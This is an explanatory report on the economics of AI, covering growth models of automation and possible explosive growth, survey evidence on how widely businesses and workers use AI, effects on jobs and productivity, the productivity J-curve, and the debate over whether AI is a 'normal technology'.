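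Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although businesses were using far more computing power than before. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have grown. This is good evidence that σ has been below one, but it doesn't establish how far below. Depending on how far, output in the last column of the table could double or be multiplied by 160,000.

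### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the weak-link model to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and a business switches to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the savings come only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, and the prices of labour and equipment don't change, then after 20 years the machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

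Nobody collects data on the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, such as assembling an engine, and estimate how far businesses had automated each one at ten-year intervals. Across American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year.

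With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks raises the effective productivity of labour by about 2.4 percent, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Labour productivity, as the model defines it, grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so people getting better at their tasks and all other causes together contributed roughly −0.1 percent. Improving machines must therefore account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP. Because machines earn about 35 percent of income, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that much growth.

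Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, but this would have raised output very little because the other two thirds would have held it back. The machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42 percent.

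The 87 percent figure depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The automation rate, which ChatGPT estimated, is a bigger problem. If the estimate is double the true rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its consistency, but an AI tool could make the same mistake every time.

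The calculation also assumes that businesses automate the most labour-intensive tasks first. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. This seems reasonable on average, though nobody has tested it across the economy.

The estimates have also changed over time. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87 percent figure comes from the March draft, which still carries a warning that the numbers may change. The general claim that growth came from using machines for more and more tasks is better supported than any of the percentages.

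### Two simulations of the future

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve both people and machines, with machines improving faster. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, and part of that output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. But new ideas become harder to find as ideas accumulate.

They ran the simulation with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

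| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have in | American business as a whole | The computer industry |
| Their lead over people's improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth | Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

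The second simulation starts in about 2020 with growth at twice the actual rate, so it is better read as a test of how much weak links slow growth. Even if every machine in the economy improved as quickly as computers have, the growth explosion would take about 40 years.

In the first simulation, growth accelerates so slowly that opposite assumptions about the distant future make no visible difference for 75 years. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the intermediate case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

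That intermediate case is much closer to an explosion than the 2.5 percent suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback between automation, output and research in a single number, Φ (phi). Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth. They estimate Φ at 0.95 when AI continues past patterns, and assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. Growth therefore approaches 19 percent a year, though extremely slowly. If Φ were 0.90 the eventual rate would be 9 percent, and if it were 0.98 it would be 49 percent. Historical data can't measure Φ that precisely, so they say little about the distant future. In the simulation based on computers, Φ is about 2.

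The model may still overstate growth because it assumes that doubling research spending doubles the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the difficulty of dividing research into parallel tasks could matter much more once AI makes research inputs grow very quickly.

Jones gave somewhat higher figures in a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay. In the scenario he now called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady improvement of computer chips, growth reached 13 percent a year, which the blog Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. In the scenario where AI continues past patterns, growth still rose only to 3 percent.

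### Models in which growth explodes

Jones also helped develop one of the best-known models of explosive growth. In 2019 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. That work already emphasised bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti build on it.

Full automation makes such a difference because it stops the returns to investment from diminishing. Normally, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If machines do every task, doubling the machines doubles output.

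Suppose that machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, that owners reinvest 20 percent of it, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by $8 minus $5, or 3 percent a year. If research doubles the machines' productivity, they produce $80, owners reinvest $16, and the stock grows by 11 percent. Another doubling raises this to 27 percent. Nothing in the model stops this acceleration if machines also do the research, but if people still had to do some essential task, their limited number would stop it.

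Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask whether partial automation could be enough for explosive growth. Their model links two feedback loops, one in research inside AI companies and one in the wider economy. In the first, AI helps to improve algorithms and computer chips, which makes AI cheaper and more capable. In the second, AI raises output, which pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

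*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of its authors' own research, calculates that to cause explosive growth, AI would have to automate only 13 percent of the tasks that people do, if it automated the same share in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because researchers have run into diminishing returns much more slowly with chips than elsewhere. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

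These results assume that σ is exactly one, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers would make each one less valuable, because the economy would already have plenty of what they do. Growth could still explode if AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough to put the extra workers to use. Davidson and colleagues also point out that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth.

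There is a historical reason to doubt the 13 percent threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's count, American businesses have automated about 13 percent of their remaining human tasks every eight years since 1950, and growth has not accelerated. This is not a direct test, because earlier machines did much less of the research into their own successors than AI may do. But many of them did automate parts of research, as Jones notes, and weak links would explain why growth still stayed near 2 percent.

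Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has similar loops and an interactive version that anyone can run. It links investment in computing power, better algorithms and the automation of tasks to economy-wide output. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that Epoch AI has suggested growth could exceed 20 percent a year once certain preconditions are met. At that rate, output would double in less than four years, roughly Christiano's boundary for a slow takeoff.

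An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined nine objections to such forecasts, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. It tentatively judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Questions it left open included how strictly governments would regulate AI and how quickly automation could proceed.

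### Estimates for the next ten years

Other economists have made much lower estimates for a shorter period. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, Acemoglu's estimate adds up to less than 1 percent more output from the same inputs, and Aghion and Bunel's to about 7 percent.

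The sevenfold difference has little to do with explosive growth. Acemoglu adds up the savings on the tasks he expects AI to affect within the decade, so the result depends mainly on how many tasks those are and how much AI saves on each. He does not include AI that improves itself by speeding up research. His estimate may therefore be a reasonable forecast of what the AI of 2024 could do once businesses adopted it, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop.

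### Why the forecasts differ

Three assumptions account for most of the distance between 2.5 percent growth in 2075 and an explosion within six years: the elasticity between tasks, the pace of automation, and whether machines eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for estimating Φ that shows how the first two interact:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x* / (1 − σ)) / 3%.

Here *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 percent is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3 percent is the initial growth rate of total output. The middle column below uses their preferred elasticity.

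| Tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in American business | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

At the historical pace of automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 crosses the threshold, and some published estimates of σ between machines and workers are that high. At the faster pace, growth eventually explodes at every elasticity in the table. Within these ranges, whether growth explodes depends more on the pace of automation than on σ. But a low σ still delays the explosion, because output stays close to that of the scarcest tasks until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

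Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation combines the most favourable elasticity, σ = 1, with an immediate jump in automation. At that elasticity, growth can take off before AI automates the last tasks, but at σ = 0.3 it can't.

The third assumption, whether machines can eventually do every task, matters most in the long run. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth cannot explode indefinitely, but the economy could still take off, growing very fast for a while as machines take over the other tasks. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output in 95 percent of the economy would multiply total output by 3.6, and by more if workers moved to the remaining tasks. Even this 3.6-fold gain, if it came within a decade, would mean growth of almost 14 percent a year.

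### The objection that history leaves out general AI

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the mathematics but reject using past automation to predict AI's effects. Each earlier machine did a narrow set of tasks, and engineers had to invent a new one for the next set. A sufficiently general AI could learn the next task by itself.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. This has barely affected the data that Jones and Tonetti use, which end between 2017 and 2023. Their historical trend implies a long tail of tasks that machines will take over very slowly. Their examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030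 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once machines can do all the necessary human work, σ would no longer determine how much a shortage of human labour holds growth back. Inputs such as energy would be the remaining weak links.

The blogger attributes nearly all of this disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around the end of this decade, and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. He relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. But METR's measure covers work on a computer, so it is weak evidence about when robots will be able to lift patients or pull wires through old walls. The objection is much stronger for cognitive work, because AI has improved at many kinds of it at once.

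Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that there is little in the model that is specific to AI. Economists could have built it from the same parts ten years ago. He proposes several changes:

- **Aim research at the bottlenecks.** In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back.
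- **Separate AI research from other research.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself much faster than it improves, say, agriculture.
- **Add digital workers.** Companies could increase the number of AI workers by investing in them, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model.
- **Let people and machines share a task.** The model has either one or the other do it. If AI makes a nurse or a negotiator more productive, it strengthens the weak link without replacing anyone.

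Coey also doubts that ideas would stay as hard to find once AI could search and combine everything scientists have written. All of his changes would probably speed up growth, but he has not built a model that shows by how much, and he concedes that economists usually expect critics of a model to offer one of their own.

Jones's main answer to the objection is the simulation that breaks with the past, in which machines improve much faster throughout the economy. This answers the objection only partly, because the machines still take over tasks one after another, in an order that Jones and Tonetti fitted to the period since 1950. A general AI might become able to do a large share of the remaining tasks at about the same time. Historical data can't show how likely that is, because no earlier technology could have done it.

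Jones also has evidence that the last parts of a job can be hard to automate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, since they do much besides reading scans. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since their breakthrough in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. These cases show that being good at most of a job is not enough to replace the person doing it. They are weaker evidence about a system that can also learn the rest of the job.

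Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the changes take 30 years rather than five. He also thinks the harms could come before the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one of an economy's weak links, while growth requires people to strengthen nearly all of them. Somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made much difference to economic growth.

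## How far AI has spread through the economy and with what effect

More than a billion people use AI, but only about one in six American employees uses it at work every day, and most executives have seen no effect on their company's productivity or employment. AI's economic effects may turn out to be small, or companies may have barely begun the changes that would produce large ones.

### From access to reorganised work

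OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, CTV News reported. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. The research firm Sacra cites an OpenAI product lead who put the number at 1.2 billion in November, roughly one person in seven worldwide. These figures count someone who asks for a single recipe the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, so they measure access more than reliance.

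American surveys give a better idea of how deeply AI is used. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks how often employees use AI at work. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest results from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report for the consulting firm McKinsey, asked 1,719 people in many industries what AI had done for their organisations.

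| Depth of use | Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People worldwide who use ChatGPT in a given week | Over 1 billion |
| Business use | US businesses that use AI in any of their functions | 25% |
| Occasional use | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Regular use | US employees who use it a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Daily use | US employees who use it every day | 16% |
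| Reorganised work | Employees of AI-adopting organisations who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done there | 14% |
| Effect on profit | McKinsey respondents who credit AI with any operating profit | 37% |

Daily use of AI at work is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10 percent used it daily. Over the next twelve months, the first share grew by about a sixth and the second by more than half. But daily use is concentrated in a few industries. It is 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 percent everywhere else.

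About 7 percent of American employees strongly agree that AI has transformed their workplace. The table's figure is 14 percent because it covers only employees whose organisation has adopted AI, and about half say theirs has. In those organisations, 65 percent of employees say that AI has made them more productive, in most cases apparently because they do the same job somewhat faster rather than because their work has been reorganised.

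The share of respondents to McKinsey's survey who see an effect on profit has not changed since 2025, although more of their organisations are now expanding AI beyond trials. Only about 6 percent attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant. These answers are judgements, since company accounts do not list AI's contribution separately. More than a third of the respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, so the typical business has probably benefited less from AI than the survey suggests.

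Eighty percent of the same respondents say that AI has improved their own productivity. But when an analyst finishes a report an hour early, the company profits only if she uses the hour for something it can sell, or if it can manage with fewer analysts. Either change requires someone to reorganise the work. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the companies with the largest gains tend to redesign their procedures around AI rather than insert it into existing ones, though this may be because well-managed companies are better at both redesign and making a profit.

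### Why surveys of firms and workers disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, while about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right because one is a share of firms and the other is a share of individuals.

Most of the gap comes from differences in firm size. A survey of businesses usually counts a corner shop and a bank once each. If nine shops with ten employees each don't use AI and a bank with 90 employees does, only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but the bank employs half of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms nationwide used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

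That still leaves a nine-point gap between the firm and worker figures. Many employees use a chatbot on their own initiative, and the person who fills in the firm's survey may not know about it. If the surveys are otherwise comparable, this informal use must account for more than nine points, because many people at AI-using firms don't use AI themselves, which lowers the worker figure.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that writes its advertisements with AI counts as a user. Results from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable. Under the new question, the share of businesses using AI has risen from about 18 to 25 percent in a year. If it kept rising by seven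 percentage points a year, half of American businesses would use AI by the middle of 2030.

AI adoption among businesses is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months ago, and they expect it to reach 28.2 percent in the next six months.

Surveys of executives give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The Census Bureau found 18 percent in the same months. Different samples of firms probably explain much of the difference, and executives may also count uses that other respondents would consider too minor to mention.

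Surveys of workers differ on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three of them. Two show use rising towards 50 percent of employees, and one shows a recent fall.

### Faster than the personal computer

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, at least by the share of people who use it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) compared adoption by the number of years since each technology's first mass-market product. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer 20 percent after three, the earliest point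 with data. By May 2026 the share for generative AI was 62 percent, according to the Stanford lab. Generative AI is also ahead of the personal computer at work, but by a smaller margin.

The comparison is fair on dates but less fair on effort, because a family in the 1980s had to buy an expensive computer, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Many people who count as AI users therefore use it very little. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted with between 1 and 7 percent of all working hours. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

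AI has spread more slowly where it has to be built into machinery. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, even though most had digitized long before. Managers most often cited its cost or said they had no use for it. Plants with cloud computing and structured ways of managing production were more likely to have adopted AI. Earlier technologies that needed new equipment also spread slowly.

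### What companies and workers have noticed

About nine in ten executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent.

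The executives described nothing like an economic takeoff. A gain of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. That rate is between the ten-year forecasts of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, although those forecasts are for total factor productivity and the executives were thinking of their own firms.

The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so they don't cover the stronger agents released later in 2026. Executives may also forecast such a fast-changing technology poorly, but they have little reason to overlook large gains that have already happened. In the Stanford lab's newer round, from May to July 2026, on balance only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Any large effect in that period would have to come mainly from deeper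 use by firms that already have AI.

Workers report larger effects than executives do. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, found that 33 percent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, including 9 percent who said it saved them eight hours or more. That 9 percent accounted for over half of all the time saved. Most workers, 55 percent, did not use AI regularly.

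These shares imply a minimum average saving for the whole workforce. If 9 percent of workers save eight hours a week and another 24 percent save one, the average across all workers is 0.96 hours, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. Bick and colleagues estimated a saving of 1.4 percent of working hours in late 2024. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison only suggests an increase. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as the experiment with experienced programmers showed.

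### Jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. In June the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of American jobs.

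Layoff counts are also an unreliable guide to what AI is doing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 planned cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, as Lichtenberg reports. This drop does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to do office work. A few large announcements probably account for the May peak, and companies can choose which reason to give. Some may be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work.

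Employment statistics don't depend on what companies say about themselves. Goldman finds that industries that use more AI have had slower payroll growth and higher unemployment, and that the losses are clearest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August the bank described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October it was warning that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). This is a correlation, and the whole labour market was weak, with total payrolls falling by 6,000 in November.

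Comparing workers within the same economy gives better evidence of AI's effect. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from the Stanford lab, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Beginners often do the routine parts of a job, which AI handles best, so they are likely to be affected first. Employers could produce this gap by hiring fewer graduates, without laying anyone off, and the estimate depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without AI.

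Surveys of employers suggest that AI is shifting employment between kinds of jobs rather than reducing it overall. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 734 executives, found little sign that AI would reduce total employment soon. Large companies planned reductions, while small ones expected modest growth. Demand for technical skills was rising relative to routine clerical work, which was declining. Past expectations of job cuts have been too high. About twice as many of McKinsey's survey respondents predicted AI-related cuts in 2025 as reported any a year later.

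The most visible jobs AI has created so far are in construction. Goldman estimates that since 2022, employment in the kinds of construction that data centres need has risen 319,000 above the industry's normal trend. Most of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose about 1.2 percent in the quarter itself, which would compound to 4.9 percent if that pace lasted a year. Over the previous twelve months, it rose 2.4 percent.

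Productivity growth is more informative when averaged over several years. It has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. This is a real improvement, but it only brings growth back to about its 2.2 percent average since 1947. The period also includes three years before ChatGPT was released.

The bureau does not estimate how much of this growth comes from AI, but workers' reports of saved time allow a rough guess. If the time saved rose from 1.4 to 2.4 percent of working hours between late 2024 and summer 2026, and people used all of it productively, AI added about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, a quarter of the recent rate. If they spent half of it on longer breaks or on checking the AI's work, AI added about 0.3 points. Most executives would say that AI added nothing to growth.

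Official statistics are too imprecise to show which of these answers is right. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent. That revision of 1.3 percentage points is twice the most that AI seems likely to have contributed.

Productivity growth doesn't look as broad across industries as it was in the surge of the 1920s. Output per hour fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing over the past year, while it rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations as a whole. AI may also be raising output because of spending on it rather than because of its use. American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of national output. Total factor productivity would therefore be a better guide than output per hour to whether AI is making the economy more efficient.

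### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics understate the productivity gains from a general-purpose technology when it is new and overstate them later. National accounts mostly leave out the value of reorganising a company around the technology, because nobody sells the reorganisation.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten of the workers stop making goods to reorganise the firm around the system. In the third year those ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units.

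| | Before | Each of years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising the firm | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units of goods | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Value of reorganisation produced, in units | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Return on the finished reorganisation, in units | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrected productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

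In the first two years, statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If they counted the reorganisation as output, valued at the ten units the ten workers would otherwise have made, output would still be 100 units and productivity would not fall.

In the third year, the statistics overstate productivity instead. The firm now owns a better way of working that took 20 units to create. If such an investment has to earn 20 percent a year to be worthwhile, 4 of the 115 units are the return on it, as they would be if the firm had bought a machine. The statistics leave this asset out of the firm's inputs, so those 4 units show up as higher productivity. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent from its low point, while the corrected figure rises by 11 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly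 in the shape of a J.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this correction to computer hardware and software, they found that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. In an earlier version, from 2018, they put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. The gap therefore grew by about 0.3 points a year, which is too little to explain the slowdown after the computer boom. They also found a similar effect from AI, which was small but growing.

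A J-curve can hide a productivity gain only while companies keep moving more people into reorganisation. If the ten workers in the example stayed there permanently, measured productivity would start lower but then grow normally. To hide half a percentage point of productivity growth each year, American employers would have to move an extra half a percent of all workers, around 800,000 people, into uncounted work annually.

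### Evidence from factories

The best evidence of a J-curve among firms that adopt AI comes from American manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the Census Bureau to collect data for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first in plants that adopted AI, and gains came later. Early adopters that got through the initial decline grew faster on average than other firms.

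The losses were partly real, unlike in the worked example, where the firm loses nothing because reorganisation is as valuable as the goods it replaces. The factories accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found that profitability fell as well. In MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and requires changes throughout a company.

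Such studies may overstate the benefit of AI if better factories adopt it and would have done well anyway. The related study of adoption reduces this worry, since a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. A more serious problem is that the later gains apply only to firms that survived the early losses. If many others gave up on AI or closed, the average return on adopting it was lower than the survivors' results suggest. The data also end before ChatGPT's release. An office assistant requires much less change than software that inspects parts on a production line, which needs sensors, robots and a new layout, so the early losses from adopting an assistant could be smaller and end sooner.

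### Telling a J-curve from a small effect

A technology in the low part of a J-curve looks the same in the productivity statistics as one that does very little, but a J-curve requires companies to invest heavily in reorganisation. Most firms show little sign of that investment. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with the typical firm mostly paying for subscriptions and, unlike in earlier waves of technology, adding little equipment. They still think the productivity gains are real and that the revenue from them arrives late.

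Shallow use is a third possibility, and the most likely one for the typical firm. A company that has bought some chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else is not going through the disruption of reorganising, so its weak results are not evidence that large gains are on the way, or that AI could do little for it if it did reorganise. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts were in much the same position.

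Better data could distinguish among the three. The most useful would be a count of the hours firms spend on retraining, redesigning procedures and building their own AI tools. If AI is in the low part of a J-curve, that count should be high and rising. Surveys record whether a firm uses AI, but seldom how many people it has moved from other work to make AI useful.

Researchers could also follow firms from the date they adopted AI. If the gains follow a J-curve, firms that adopted it in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of those that adopted it in 2025, and firms that reorganised most should first do worse and then better than those that only bought subscriptions. If AI has little effect, the early adopters will never pull ahead. The comparison has to include firms that failed or abandoned AI, and it would be stronger where chance decided who went first, for example if a company introduced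 AI in randomly chosen branches a year before the others.

Anyone who predicts a productivity J-curve should say in advance how long the dip will last, since otherwise no run of disappointing figures could count as evidence against it. The Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Linking those answers to the same firms' later sales, payrolls and closures would show within a few years which firms were investing in AI rather than only subscribing to AI services.

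## Whether AI can supply its own complementary innovations

Most companies that use AI have not yet reorganised around it. Factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until people had worked out new layouts and built power networks. AI can do some of this kind of work itself, such as writing software, drawing up plans and carrying out research. If it can produce the complementary innovations it needs, past delays may be a poor guide to how long its effects will take.

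### The case for a normal delay

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. They think AI methods, products and adoption will each face separate obstacles that slow progress.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety limits how fast AI is adopted in high-stakes uses. Its evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most of these uses relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that their makers did not foresee. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection,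 that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence at length, then disputes it.

Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better cars can handle harder roads and collect better data there. But that loop took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand only a little at a time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that if most of AI's future learning works this way, each round of progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

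In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that weren't holding it back. Earlier technologies have already made those parts quick, and regulation or other outside constraints tend to slow the rest. In law and scientific research, faster work may also just intensify competition, as when both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many documents and neither is better off.

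Limits of this kind lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits "are (and should be) external", which makes their thesis partly a recommendation. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. But he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

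### The reply

Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expect superintelligence soon usually think it will transform the world shortly after it arrives. On this view, electricity took decades to transform industry because people had to devise and build everything needed to use it, including new factory layouts. A capable AI could do this kind of work itself by studying a company's procedures, writing the code that connects it to the company's old systems, and training the staff.

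AI also needs less preparation than most technologies because people can talk to it. The AI Futures Project compares using it to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious organisations, and that the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

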